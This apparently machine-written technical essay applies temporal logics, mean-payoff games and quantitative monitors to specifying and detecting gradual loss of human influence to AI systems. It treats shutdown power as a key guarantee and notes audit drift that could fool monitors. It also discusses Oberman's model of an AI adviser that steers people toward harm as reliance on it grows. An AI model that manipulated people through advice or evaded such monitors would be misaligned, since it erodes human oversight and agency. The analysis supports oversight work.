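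Forejt and Krčál's algorithm for decision processes covers only frequency 1. Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, allow any frequency, provided that "until" doesn't appear inside either version of "always". Their algorithm finds a suitable controller in doubly exponential time, as for ordinary LTL. Removing that restriction is likely to be difficult, because *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) shows that an algorithm for the full logic would also solve the positivity problem. This is the notoriously hard question of whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence, like the Fibonacci numbers, ever becomes negative.

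For systems without chance, *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties* shows how to compute the optimal long-run frequency of some useful conditions in polynomial time. One such condition is that influence stays at or above 0.35 until it recovers to 0.8.

### Why not add a counter to the model?

A sceptic could say that none of these logics is necessary. If the model's state includes a variable for the total shortfall so far, Sum(s) ≤ 5 becomes an ordinary state predicate, and plain LTL can express the rest of the formula.

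The sceptic is right about loss budgets, since a finite counter is enough for a bounded total, and also about averages over a finite horizon. If h is always a multiple of 0.005, summing it monthly for a century gives at most 240,001 possible totals, which a computer can handle. Separate sums for the economy and politics would have about 58 billion combinations, so the method can still require a lot of computation.

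*A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic for series of known length, in which formulas can state whether a target frequency is still achievable. If an image generator must produce three men and three women in six pictures of engineers, the target is still achievable after three men in a row but not after four. Checking this only requires counting the men and the pictures so far. The logic makes such requirements easier to write, but a finite counter could also check them.

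The objection fails when the total has no bound, as with the running average over an unlimited future. Adding a counter for the savings turns Avg(h) ≥ 0.8 into a state predicate, but it also makes the model infinite, so the usual algorithms for finite models no longer apply. A limit average isn't a state predicate even with the counter, because no finite part of the history determines it.

Changing the requirement can often avoid the problem. Suppose the account for the threshold of 0.8 can hold at most 1. The balance then has only 201 possible values, plus one for "overdrawn". The slow decline fails at step 40 and the sudden drop at step 52, while the short dip just passes, with a balance of exactly 0 at step 51. After 1,000 good steps, a fall to 0.4 now breaks the requirement on its third step instead of its 251st. The cap makes the requirement easier to check. It also makes it better suited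 to influence, because a long good period no longer offsets a long bad one that follows.

Adding a counter to the state also lets the total affect what happens next. In the logics of Boker and colleagues, formulas can refer to the totals, but the totals never affect which steps the model can take. In a Petri net, a kind of model with unbounded counters, some steps are possible only while certain counters are high enough. *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024) reports that model checking Petri nets is undecidable even for the logic of AG and EF, except for nets whose reachable counter values form a sufficiently regular set. A realistic model of gradual disempowerment would need accumulated losses to affect which steps are possible, because past losses of influence make recovery harder. To keep such a model finite, its builders could set a level of accumulated loss beyond which further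 losses don't change what people can still do.

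## Guaranteeing long-run influence against other agents

The earlier formula AG EF(h ≥ 0.8) requires a path back to high influence from every reachable state, but that path may depend on choices that people don't control, such as a government giving up its emergency powers. A single trace is even less informative, because it records only how much influence people had, not how much they could have secured. On the steady path, for example, h is always 0.9, which could be because people can stop anyone from lowering it or because nobody has tried.

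Suppose again that influence is 0.9 in normal times and 0.3 under an emergency government. The government can declare an emergency after any normal step and renew it as often as it likes. People may have the right to veto a renewal, and a veto restores normal government for at least one step.

| Long-run average influence | With a veto | Without a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Best history | 0.9 | 0.9 |
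| Worst history | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Highest average people can guarantee | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If people veto every renewal, the worst the government can do is alternate between normal and emergency steps, which averages 0.6. The veto changes only the average that people can guarantee. The best and worst possible histories stay the same, since people might never use it.

Game-based logics can express the last row of the table. Like the power metrics discussed earlier, they concern ability, but they describe whether a group can reach one fixed goal whatever everyone else does. The applications to h are again illustrations.

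### Alternating-time temporal logic with mean payoff

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) and its more expressive version ATL\* describe systems with several agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and these choices together determine the next state. A strategy specifies an agent's action after every possible history. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in coalition C have a joint strategy that makes the temporal formula ψ true however the remaining agents act.

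ATL\* can express that people can keep a system safe, but not how much influence they keep on average while doing so. Najib attaches a mean-payoff constraint Λ to the operator. Each state carries one or more numbers, and Λ is a list of lower bounds on their long-run averages, all of which must hold. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_Λ ψ is true if the coalition C has a single joint strategy under which every outcome satisfies both ψ and Λ. If Λ is empty, the formula means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ in ATL\*.

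With mp_h for the lower mean payoff of h, we can write

⟨⟨people⟩⟩_(mp_h ≥ q) G(request → F done)

This means people can ensure both that all requested work eventually gets done and that their average influence is at least q, whatever firms, governments and AI systems do. In the emergency example, if the work gets done under either kind of government, then with the veto the formula is true for q = 0.6 and false for any higher q.

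### Two robots in a warehouse

In Najib's main example, two robots carry pallets from two loading bays, each of which supplies its own production line. The robots can make a delivery only if they choose the same bay. If other traffic blocks the aisle, the robots enter a recovery state, and a safety controller then clears the aisle for their next attempt. A delivery gives its production line a reward of 4, and each visit to the recovery state gives both lines a reward of −1.

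The robots have to serve both bays infinitely often, and the average for each line should be as high as possible. Suppose they alternate between the bays and the traffic blocks them whenever it can. Each delivery then takes three steps: staging, recovery and delivery. Over six steps, each line gains 4 from its own delivery and loses a total of 2 from the two recoveries, so its average is 2/6 = 1/3.

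No strategy can guarantee that both lines average more than 1/3. Against this traffic, every delivery adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the combined total and takes at least three steps, so the combined average is at most 2/3. If both lines averaged more than 1/3, the combined average would exceed 2/3.

If the traffic never blocked the aisle, the same alternating strategy would give each line an average of 1. An observer who saw only that history would overestimate the robots' guaranteed average by a factor of three.

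### Goals that conflict

The robots can also guarantee an average of 1 for either line alone by always serving its bay. Even when the traffic blocks every first attempt, that line gains 4 − 1 = 3 every three steps. But the robots cannot guarantee an average of 1 for both lines at the same time.

A temporal goal can conflict with a mean-payoff goal in the same way. Najib proves this with a game in which a single agent chooses once between two options. One leads to a state where a condition p holds forever and the payoff is 0, and the other leads to a state where p never holds and the payoff is 1. The agent can guarantee either "always p" or an average payoff of 1, but no strategy achieves both.

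A ministry might have to choose permanently between human caseworkers, who keep influence at 1 but never clear the backlog, and an automated system that clears the backlog but leaves people with no influence. If the two goals are checked separately, it is true that the ministry can clear the backlog and true that it can preserve human influence, but it cannot do both. The specification therefore has to put both goals under one strategic operator, as the formula with mp_h does.

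### Strategies that need unlimited memory

Some guarantees require a strategy to remember an ever-growing amount. Suppose people either review a decision (h = 1) or delegate it to an AI system (h = 0). Delegation must recur forever because some of the work depends on it. This requirement is G F d, where d marks a delegated step.

If people delegate only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, they delegate 10 of the first 1,000 steps and 20 of the first million. The average rises from 0.99 to 0.99998 and tends to 1, so the mean payoff is exactly 1.

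No strategy with finite memory can match this. Suppose the strategy is a machine with m internal states, and its state alone determines whether to delegate. After at most m steps the machine returns to an earlier state, and its behaviour repeats from then on. The repeating part has at most m steps and must include a delegation, since otherwise delegation would stop. The average is therefore at most 1 − 1/m. A machine that delegates once every m steps achieves this bound, so an average of 0.99 requires 100 states, and larger machines can come as close to 1 as we like.

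Najib proves that this holds for mean-payoff guarantees in general. For a single mean-payoff bound, finite memory is enough to achieve any threshold strictly below the best that unlimited memory can achieve. The memory required can grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator. Achieving a threshold of 999,999/1,000,000 here requires a million internal states, even though the threshold can be written in a few digits.

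The difference between an average influence of 0.99 and 1 hardly matters. The more serious problem is the earlier loophole in reverse: AI systems now get a share of decisions that shrinks toward zero. Requiring at least one delegation in every ten consecutive steps closes this loophole. The best possible average is then 0.9, which a finite-state machine can achieve by counting to ten.

### Building a strategy from a specification

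Model checking determines whether a strategy exists, while synthesis constructs one. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Bohy, Bruyère and colleagues, 2012) presents a method that takes an LTL formula, a weight for each signal and a threshold. It looks for a controller that satisfies the formula and keeps the average weight at or above the threshold, whatever inputs the controller receives.

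In one of their examples, a server gives two clients access to a resource that only one can use at a time. The server's score drops by 1 for each step the first client waits and by 2 for each step the second waits, and the server must eventually grant every request. If both clients ask constantly, the best strategy serves the second client nearly always and the first more and more rarely, for an average score of −1 per step. A server that can count only to k must serve the first client once every k steps, which makes the second client wait and lowers the average to −(1 + 1/k).

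Under finite memory, Bohy and colleagues show that a mean-payoff requirement is equivalent to an *energy* requirement, which says that the running total of each step's value minus the threshold must never fall below some fixed level −c. This matters for human influence because mean payoff alone ignores any finite beginning. If people guarantee an average of 0.6 with a finite-memory strategy, their accumulated influence can fall only a bounded amount behind 0.6 per step. The bound may be large, and a c of 600,000 would allow a million steps without influence, but people can calculate it from the strategy and the model before they rely on either.

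Delegating less and less often offers no such limit at its threshold of 1. Each delegation adds 1 to the total shortfall, which grows without bound, though more and more slowly. This is another reason to prefer finite-memory strategies, even when their average is slightly lower.

The energy version is also easier to solve in practice. Bohy and colleagues reduce it to a game in which the controller only has to avoid bad states. Their tool, Acacia+, starts with a small value of c and raises it until it finds a controller.

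### The cost of checking

Najib's model-checking algorithm has four steps:

1. It evaluates the innermost strategic formulas first and replaces each with a label on the states where it is true.
2. It turns simultaneous moves into alternating ones. The coalition moves first and the others respond. They gain nothing from seeing the coalition's move, because the guarantee already has to hold against opponents who know its strategy.
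3. It translates the temporal goal into an automaton and runs it alongside the game. The alternating moves add an extra state to each round, which would make "next" refer to the wrong moment, so the automaton advances only once per round.
4. It solves the resulting *mean-payoff parity game*, in which the coalition must make the automaton accept and also meet the mean-payoff constraint.

Model checking with one mean-payoff bound is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Model checking ATL\* is already this hard, so adding mean payoff doesn't raise the complexity class. Bohy and colleagues get the same result for synthesis, which is equally hard for plain LTL. With several bounds, the problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete if strategies have finite memory, but Najib leaves open the case of unlimited memory. Using separate thresholds for economic and political influence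 therefore falls under the open case unless strategies are restricted to finite memory.

Algorithms for mean-payoff games without a temporal goal have improved rapidly. In March 2026, Ohlmann (2026) noted in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that nobody knew a deterministic algorithm that avoids exponential running time. By early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed algorithms by an OpenAI model, with running times that grow only slightly faster than a polynomial. The polynomial-time algorithm by Lu and colleagues followed in November. It uses a construction from OpenAI's work on linear programming, and the bound on its number of operations doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs.

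Lu and colleagues first solve a discounted version of the game. Their algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and calculates what each strategy guarantees against the best reply. Every round at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees, and the strategies are optimal when the gap reaches zero. Random states make the calculation much slower, because each additional one can double the exponent in the bound on the running time. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information and mentions no limit on the number of random states.

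Older methods were often fast in practice. One of them, strategy iteration, repeatedly improves a player's strategy. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps explain its speed by proving that a variant takes polynomial time on average when small random changes are made to the input.

Najib's fourth step requires solving the harder games that also have a parity condition. The algorithm in *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games*, by Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, slows down as the payoffs get larger. According to Soleymani and Farina, OpenAI's preprints include a quasipolynomial algorithm for these games too. Faster game-solving helps when the formula is short and the model is large, which is the more likely combination for human influence. It doesn't remove the doubly exponential worst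 case, because the automaton for a long formula can itself be that large.

### Discounting in Strategy Logic

A mean-payoff guarantee does not depend on how long people wait for their influence to return. Even if emergencies could last a thousand steps, people would still be guaranteed an average of 0.6, provided that a thousand normal steps followed each one. A discounted formula can penalise the wait.

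Strategy Logic resembles ATL\* but gives strategies names, so a formula can state which agent uses which strategy. In *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023), Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel add discounted "until" operators like those described earlier. "There is a strategy" takes the highest value over strategies, and "for all strategies" takes the lowest. We can then put the earlier formula for delayed recovery into a game:

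∃x ∀y (people, x) (others, y) G F_λ h

People choose a strategy x, everyone else replies with y, and the score is the value of G F_λ h on the resulting history. With λ = 0.95, the veto guarantees a score of 0.855, because people in an emergency wait one step for an influence of 0.9. The score is 0.3 without a veto, and also 0.3 with the thousand-step emergencies, because discounting reduces the value of such a distant recovery to almost zero.

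### Is a guarantee against everyone too strong?

The strategic operator treats everyone outside the coalition as a single opponent who knows the coalition's strategy and cares only about defeating it. People have rarely had influence that could withstand such an opponent. A strike works because the employer would rather settle than close, and an election works because officials count the votes and the losers leave office. If the employer preferred bankruptcy, or all the officials refused to count, people could guarantee very little even before AI. If the highest guaranteed q was already near zero in 1990, it can't measure how much influence people have lost since.

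According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, people have much of their influence because others need them. *Rational verification* can take such incentives into account by checking only outcomes that are stable when every agent pursues its own goals. One notion of stability is the *core*, the set of outcomes that no coalition has both the power and the incentive to abandon. Najib's logic can express that a coalition can improve on fixed payoffs, for example that workers can secure more than 0.4. It can't directly express the core, because the payoffs a coalition must beat differ between outcomes, while the thresholds in a formula are fixed numbers.

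But AI may change these incentives. An employer who can replace the whole workforce no longer loses much from a strike, so an analysis based on today's incentives would overstate people's future influence. A guarantee that holds whatever other agents do remains valid when their interests change, as long as the model still includes everything they can do. Such a guarantee is too strong as a general definition of influence, but it is a reasonable standard for a few powers that everything else depends on, such as the ability to shut down an AI system or remove a government.

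For other powers, a better option is to restrict what the opponents can do. Najib's formulas can make the temporal goal conditional on an assumption, but the mean-payoff constraint has to hold in every outcome. An assumption that protects average influence should therefore be built into the model, like the safety controller that clears the aisle for the robots. For example, under the earlier rule of five normal steps before each emergency, people with a veto can guarantee 0.8 instead of 0.6, as long as the courts reliably enforce the rule.

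Changing the coalition can show how much people depend on AI. Suppose emergency decrees have become so complex that people can veto a renewal in time only if an AI system analyses the decree for them. Together with the system, people can guarantee a long-run influence of 0.6, but alone they can guarantee only 0.3. They have the other 0.3 only while the system cooperates. The power metric described earlier does not measure this difference.

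In other ways the standard is too weak. It treats millions of people as one coalition that sees the whole state of the game, coordinates perfectly and never makes a mistake. It also requires only that a good strategy exists, not that anyone knows it or uses it. Dorfman and Zwick give an example in which a player's best reply to an optimal opponent is not itself optimal. The same can happen with the veto. Suppose the government declares an emergency whenever it can but never tries to renew one, because people would veto the renewal. Average influence is 0.6, and the veto appears to do nothing. If people let the veto lapse, the average stays at 0.6 until the government notices, but the highest average they can guarantee falls to 0.3 immediately.

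## What a monitor can tell from a finite record

Every record of influence stops at the present, but many of the scores described so far depend on an infinite history. A monitor, a program that reads a trace step by step, can therefore report only what holds for every possible continuation. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) starts from an imaginary "ghost monitor", which always has the exact set of values that the score could still take. The applications to h are again illustrations.

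### Safety and liveness

For a yes-or-no requirement, the set contains "true", "false" or both. The requirement is a *safety* property if every violation shows up after finitely many steps. G(h ≥ 0.5) is a safety property. The slow decline violates it at step 81, and nothing later can change that. A *liveness* property is one that no finite record can rule out. G F(h ≥ 0.8) is an example, because influence could still recover after a thousand years at 0.1. Every requirement can be written as a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". A requirement is *co-safe* if, whenever it holds, a finite record can confirm it. F(h < 0.5) is co-safe.

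The quantitative versions concern claims about a score. A score is safe if every false claim that its value is at least v can eventually be refuted from a finite record, and co-safe if the same holds for claims that its value is at most v. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the time between requests and grants. The shortest wait is safe, since a single wait of three ticks refutes the claim that every wait lasts at least four. The longest wait is co-safe. No finite record refutes either kind of claim about the average wait, because later waits can still move the average to any value.

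The scores for influence sort in the same way:

| Score | Can a finite record refute every claim that is too high? | Every claim that is too low? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst margin over an unlimited future, G(h ≥ 0.35) | yes | no |
| Best margin over an unlimited future, F(h ≥ 0.8) | no | yes |
| Total shortfall below 0.5 over an unlimited future | no | yes |
| Any score over a fixed window, such as steps 0 to 100 | yes | yes |
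| Discounted sum | yes | yes |
| G F_λ h | yes | no |
| Mean payoff | no | no |

Before any data arrive, the worst margin of influence above a floor of 0.35 could be anything from −0.35 to 0.65. As data arrive, the upper end of this range can only fall, while the lower end stays at −0.35 because influence could still fall to zero. A monitor for this requirement can therefore detect a violation but never confirm that the requirement holds. If the requirement covers only steps 0 to 100, the range narrows to a single number at step 100.

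### Discounted sums and long-run averages

After n steps, the remaining weight in a discounted sum is λⁿ. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the possible final values span a range of width λⁿ. This width falls below 0.01 after 90 steps at λ = 0.95, 459 steps at λ = 0.99 and 4,603 steps at λ = 0.999. Boker and colleagues call a score *discounting* if its range of possible values always shrinks to zero width at a rate that doesn't depend on the history, and they prove that a score is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe. Henzinger and colleagues show that a monitor with finitely many states can approximate these scores to any desired precision.

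This precision is of limited use because it comes from giving later events so little weight. When λ is close to 1, later events count for more, and the monitor has to wait much longer for the same precision. At λ = 0.99, a record of the first 100 steps puts the slow decline's score between 0.44 and 0.81 and the steady path's between 0.57 and 0.94, so the two ranges still overlap.

Mean payoff is the opposite extreme. It is prefix-independent, so it can still take any value from 0 to 1 after any finite record, whatever average the monitor has computed so far.

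Henzinger and colleagues also define approximate safety, under which a finite record has to refute a claimed value only if it is too high by more than some error bound. Suppose a score gives 90 per cent of its weight to the discounted sum and 10 per cent to the mean payoff. As the record grows, the range of possible values shrinks towards a width of 0.1 but no further. People would have a usable estimate, and the distant future would still affect the score.

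The formula G F_λ h, which discounts only the wait for recovery, seems a better compromise. With λ = 0.99, even full influence counts as less than 0.5 if it is 69 steps away. A monitor can therefore refute the claim that the formula's value is at least 0.5 once influence has been below 0.5 for 69 steps in a row, which happens at step 118 in the sudden drop and at step 149 in the slow decline. The monitor can never confirm the claim, but it can detect a permanent drop below 0.5 whenever it happens.

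### Computing the range as data arrive

For STL formulas with time limits, Chen and colleagues extend an earlier method by Deshmukh and others that computes intervals of possible robustness for an unfinished trace:

1. For each future step, the algorithm gives every predicate its widest possible range. For h ≥ 0.5 this is −0.5 to 0.5.
2. When a value arrives, the range for that step shrinks to a single number.
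3. The algorithm then updates the larger formulas from the inside out. "And" takes the smaller of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends. The cumulative operator C^τ takes the τ-th largest lower end and the τ-th largest upper end.
4. If the lower end for the whole formula is positive, every continuation satisfies the requirement. If the upper end is negative, every continuation violates it. Either way, the monitor can report a verdict at once.

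Take C₀₋₁₀₀^86 (h ≥ 0.5), which allows influence to be below 0.5 for at most 15 of 101 steps:

| | Steady path | Slow decline | Short dip | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| Step at which the monitor can report it | 85 | 96 | 87 | 65 |

In the sudden drop, the sixteenth bad step is step 65, when the upper end of the range falls from 0.4 to −0.1. The monitor reports the slow decline 31 steps later because influence doesn't cross the threshold until step 81.

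As the window slides forward, Chen and colleagues avoid sorting all its values again at every step by keeping them in two heaps, structures that give quick access to their smallest or largest entry. One heap holds the τ largest values in the window, so its smallest entry is the robustness, and the other holds the rest. At each step, the algorithm adds the new value to one of the heaps, discards values that have left the window, and moves entries between the heaps until the first again has exactly τ. For a record of n steps and a window of w, the running time grows as n(log τ + log(w − τ)).

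In the power-grid tests, where each simulated minute has up to 600,000 steps, a naive version that recomputed the ranges recursively took about 58,600 seconds (more than 16 hours) instead of 200. In the artificial pancreas tests, where traces are much shorter, the naive version was between 10 and 38 times slower. For human influence, the difference in speed would matter mainly when searching thousands of simulated histories.

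Averaged operators need a different method, because their value depends on the best or worst margin so far at every moment in the window. Akazaki and Hasuo scan the record from right to left and keep a short list of the moments at which a new best margin occurs. Consider F̄₀₋₂₀ (h ≥ 0.6), the averaged "eventually", on the short dip. For the window that starts at step 50, the list has two entries: −0.3 from step 50 and 0.3 from step 52. These are enough to compute the earlier scores of 0.27 and −0.03. When the window moves one step to the left, the algorithm

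- drops any entry that has fallen off the right-hand end,
- removes entries at the left that are no higher than the new value,
- adds the new value, and
- corrects the total area for these changes instead of recomputing it.

The new value at step 49 is 0.3, so it replaces both entries and the score becomes 0.3. The monitor adds each value to the list once and removes it at most once, so its running time is linear.

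In Akazaki and Hasuo's falsification experiments, a round of simulation and scoring usually took about as long with averaged operators as without them, but roughly 40 to 50 per cent longer for two of the gear problems. The scan starts at the end of the record, so it suits periodic review better than live monitoring.

### Telling a slow decline from noise

All of this assumes that the monitor reads h exactly. If each reading has an error of at most 0.05, the interval method still works, but each past value becomes a range 0.1 wide. For the requirement in the last table, the sudden drop's final range is −0.15 to −0.05, so it certainly fails. The slow decline's final range is −0.075 to 0.025, so the monitor cannot tell whether it meets the requirement, even after the window has closed.

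Random errors are less harmful than this worst case because they partly cancel. Suppose each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, which is about 0.05 in the earlier audit with 100 planted errors. The slow decline loses 0.005 per step, a tenth of that, so a monitor can learn almost nothing from two successive readings. Even with readings 20 steps apart, an alarm that goes off whenever the later reading is more than 0.05 lower gives a false alarm in 24 per cent of comparisons on the steady path and misses the slow decline in 24 per cent.

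Fitting a straight line to all the readings works much better. With n readings, one per step, the slope has a standard error of

σ · √(12/(n³ − n))

To keep both false alarms and missed declines at about 5 per cent, the true slope has to be about 3.3 times this error. That gives the following number of readings:

| Loss per step | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (the slow decline) | 13 | 24 | 38 |
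| 0.0005 | 60 | 110 | 174 |

With σ = 0.05, people would need 24 readings to tell the slow decline from a steady path, and by then their influence would have fallen by about 0.12. If they knew that influence started at exactly 0.9, 16 readings would be enough. A live monitor that repeats the test after every reading has more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter limit and somewhat more data.

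The second row is encouraging because a decline ten times slower takes only four to five times as many readings to detect. People have therefore lost less by the time the monitor detects it, about 0.05 instead of 0.12. A test that uses the whole record detects slow erosion, which any test with a fixed window and tolerance misses.

The independence assumption is probably the weakest part of this calculation. If the auditors gradually plant easier errors, and the readings overstate influence by another 0.005 at each step, the slow decline looks exactly like the steady path, however many readings people collect. Such drift seems likely over decades, because the decisions AI systems make will change and the audits will have to change with them. Reusing some old test cases would help, provided the overseers don't recognise them.

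### Tools for quantitative automata

Programs such as Breach, S-TaLiRo and RTAMT compute the robustness of STL formulas, and RTAMT does so online. Scores over infinite histories need other software. *QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents the Quantitative Automata Kit, the first general tool for quantitative automata. A quantitative automaton has finitely many states and a number on every transition, and a value function turns the infinite sequence of numbers from a run into one score. QuAK supports the lowest and highest value, the lowest and highest value that recurs forever, and both versions of mean payoff. It can check whether some history scores at least v, whether all do, whether one automaton's score ever exceeds another's, and whether a score is safe or live.

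QuAK can also build a monitor that stores, for every state of a deterministic automaton, the highest and lowest scores still possible from there. This can make even mean payoff informative, because a model excludes some continuations. In the earlier model, influence is 0.9 in normal times and 0.3 in renewable emergencies. If repealing the constitution makes an emergency permanent, the mean payoff can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 before the repeal. At the repeal, the upper limit falls to 0.3, so the monitor reports a permanent loss that day. The method depends on the model's builders knowing which losses are irreversible, and in gradual disempowerment there may be no event as clear as a repeal.

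The tool can also monitor running averages. Chalupa and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone, averaging how much each steering command differed from the one before. Smoothing an erratic flight lowered the average from 12.83 to 0.15 and cut energy use by about two thirds. The same measure would work poorly for influence because, over the first 100 changes, the slow decline and the sudden drop both average 0.005 per step, while the short dip, which ends with no loss, has a higher average of 0.012.

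An automaton is nondeterministic if the same events can lead to several runs. If the best run counts, no algorithm can decide in every case whether all histories of such an automaton have a mean payoff of at least v. For discounted sums, the same question is open. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) lists discounted sums as future work, so QuAK did not yet handle one of the main scores for influence. That version added witnesses, which are histories that reach the highest possible score. QuAK can return one when it computes that score, as a finite beginning followed by a loop. People could check whether the history is realistic or exposes a mistake in the model.

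*Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2026), the latest extension, handles waiting times. A parent automaton starts a child automaton at every request. The child counts the steps until the grant, and the parent combines these counts, for example into a long-run average. An ordinary quantitative automaton can't do this because its finitely many numbers limit every score, while a wait can be any length. With emergencies as requests and their ends as grants, the tool could check whether a model allows emergencies to last 12 months or more on average, if "on average" means the upper limit of the running average. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for the lower limit.

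The number of children running at once limits what the tool can do. In tests limited to 300 seconds and 30 gigabytes of memory, finding the worst wait took 72 seconds with up to 32 pending requests and waits of up to 512 steps. Finding the average wait took 3.2 seconds for 4 pending requests and 284 seconds for 7, and the tool ran out of memory for 8, even though waits were limited to 10 steps. The tool could therefore analyse national emergencies, which rarely overlap, but not the average time that thousands of citizens wait for a human to review an automated decision, unless the model treats their cases separately.

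## The specifications applied to a model of growing reliance on AI advice

The four example histories are invented, but a fifth can come from a published model. Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* studies an AI system that can only give advice. Over a long relationship, people may ignore the advice less and less, even though their freedom to ignore it makes the system seem safe. The paper doesn't use temporal logic, so the scores of h below are again illustrative.

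### A share that grows with use

Let ε(t) be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser at step t. With probability ε(t) the person does what the message recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. The share then changes according to

ε(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · ε(t) + g · (1 − ε(t))

Here g is the growth in reliance that the current message causes, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε(t), the room left for growth, keeps the share from exceeding 1. If g stays constant, the share tends to g/(g + δ). This limit is one half if both rates are 0.01, and 1 if reliance never fades.

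Oberman's everyday example is driving directions. A driver checks an assistant's routes at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the way alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, and no single trip did noticeable harm.

Some short-term evidence suggests that reliance grows with use. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about videos over three rounds. By the third round, 15 per cent more participants went straight to the AI assistant for short videos, and 17 per cent more for long ones. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a three-week study in which people increasingly turned to a flattering assistant to interpret or judge personal matters. The trend did not differ significantly from those for two other assistants, so flattery may not have been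 the cause.

Trusting advice is also different from acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the AI advisers more convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A convincing adviser can therefore have an ε close to zero, at least at first.

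### Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still secure whatever the adviser says. For a goal u, which gives each step a payoff between 0 and 1, the guaranteed value is

W_u(x, ε) = max over plans π of (min over message policies σ of V_u(π, σ))

V_u is the expected discounted total of the payoffs, starting from state x. The person picks the best plan, the adviser replies with the most damaging messages, and the share stays fixed at ε throughout the calculation. A plan may depend on past events but not on the messages. A real driver, however, might infer traffic ahead from a recommended detour and choose a third route. Someone who draws such inferences from advice can guarantee at least as much as W_u, so the definition may overstate their loss.

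A person's power is the collection of these values, one for every possible goal. One position is at least as powerful as another if it guarantees at least as much for every goal. Unlike Turner's POWER, this definition doesn't average over imagined goals, but it leaves many positions unranked, such as those of a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can. To get a single number, Oberman uses the value for the goal the person has at the start.

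A larger share never increases the guaranteed value for any goal, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. For example, an adviser with a share of 0.5 can do everything that an adviser with a share of 0.3 can, by using the extra 0.2 to recommend what the person would have chosen anyway. Its worst messages are therefore at least as damaging.

In Oberman's smallest example, the person chooses at each step between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they would always choose the hard task. The worst adviser always recommends the easy one, so the guaranteed value per step is 1 − ε(t). This value is a natural choice for h(t).

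The guarantee falls even if the adviser never does harm. If it always recommends the person's own choice, the person still gets 1 at every step but can guarantee only 1 − ε(t). They would have no way to resist if the advice changed. The same thing happens when people let their veto lapse in the emergency example.

### The index of disempowerment

The index compares what the person could have attained alone at the start with what they can now expect to attain, given how the adviser actually behaves. It splits into three parts:

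Dis(t) = displacement + channel − credit

- *Displacement* is the drop in what the person could attain alone, from the starting state to the present one. It measures how far events have already moved against them.
- *Channel* is the gap between what they could attain alone from the present state and what they can guarantee while the share is ε(t).
- *Credit* is the amount by which the actual adviser leaves them better off than the worst possible one would.

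In the example with two tasks, displacement is always zero because only the share carries over between steps. If we rescale values so that full success at every step counts as 1, the channel term is ε(t). With the adviser that always echoes the person's own choice, the credit cancels the channel term, so the index is 0. A requirement meant to protect influence should use the guarantee instead of the index, because the index can be zero even when the guarantee is almost gone.

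A second example from the paper shows that the share does not measure how the adviser's effect on outcomes accumulates. The world is in either a good state worth 1 per step or a bad one worth 0, and nobody can leave the bad state. Without the adviser, the person stays in the good state for ever. Suppose the share is constant at 0.1 and the adviser always steers towards the bad state. The person then has a 10 per cent chance of falling into it at each step, so after 50 steps the chance of still being in the good state is 0.5 per cent.

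With h = 1 − ε, this history has h at 0.9 forever, so every formula about h has the same value on it as on the steady path. The loss is entirely in the displacement term. If we set h to the guaranteed value with a discount factor of 0.95, h starts at 0.34 and drops to 0 when the bad state arrives. That signal is better, but each of its values already discounts the future, so applying a discounted formula to it would discount the same losses twice.

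Sharma and colleagues describe a similar effect in ordinary life. People who repeatedly act on distorted beliefs may end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs instead of their own values. Relying less on AI later would not by itself change those circumstances.

### Bounds that hold while the share rises

Limiting how much each message can affect the current step does not limit the loss. Suppose that no message may change the probability of any outcome of the current step by more than ε(t). Oberman proves that every message meets this bound at every step, because the person follows the message only with probability ε(t). The bound therefore holds whether the share is 0, 0.474 or 0.99.

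The result is less surprising given that the bound rises with the share. In the two-task example, if the share grows by the rule above with g = 0.01 and δ = 0, a fixed limit of 0.1 would be broken at step 11. But according to the paper, even a fixed limit on single messages can't reliably detect a rising share.

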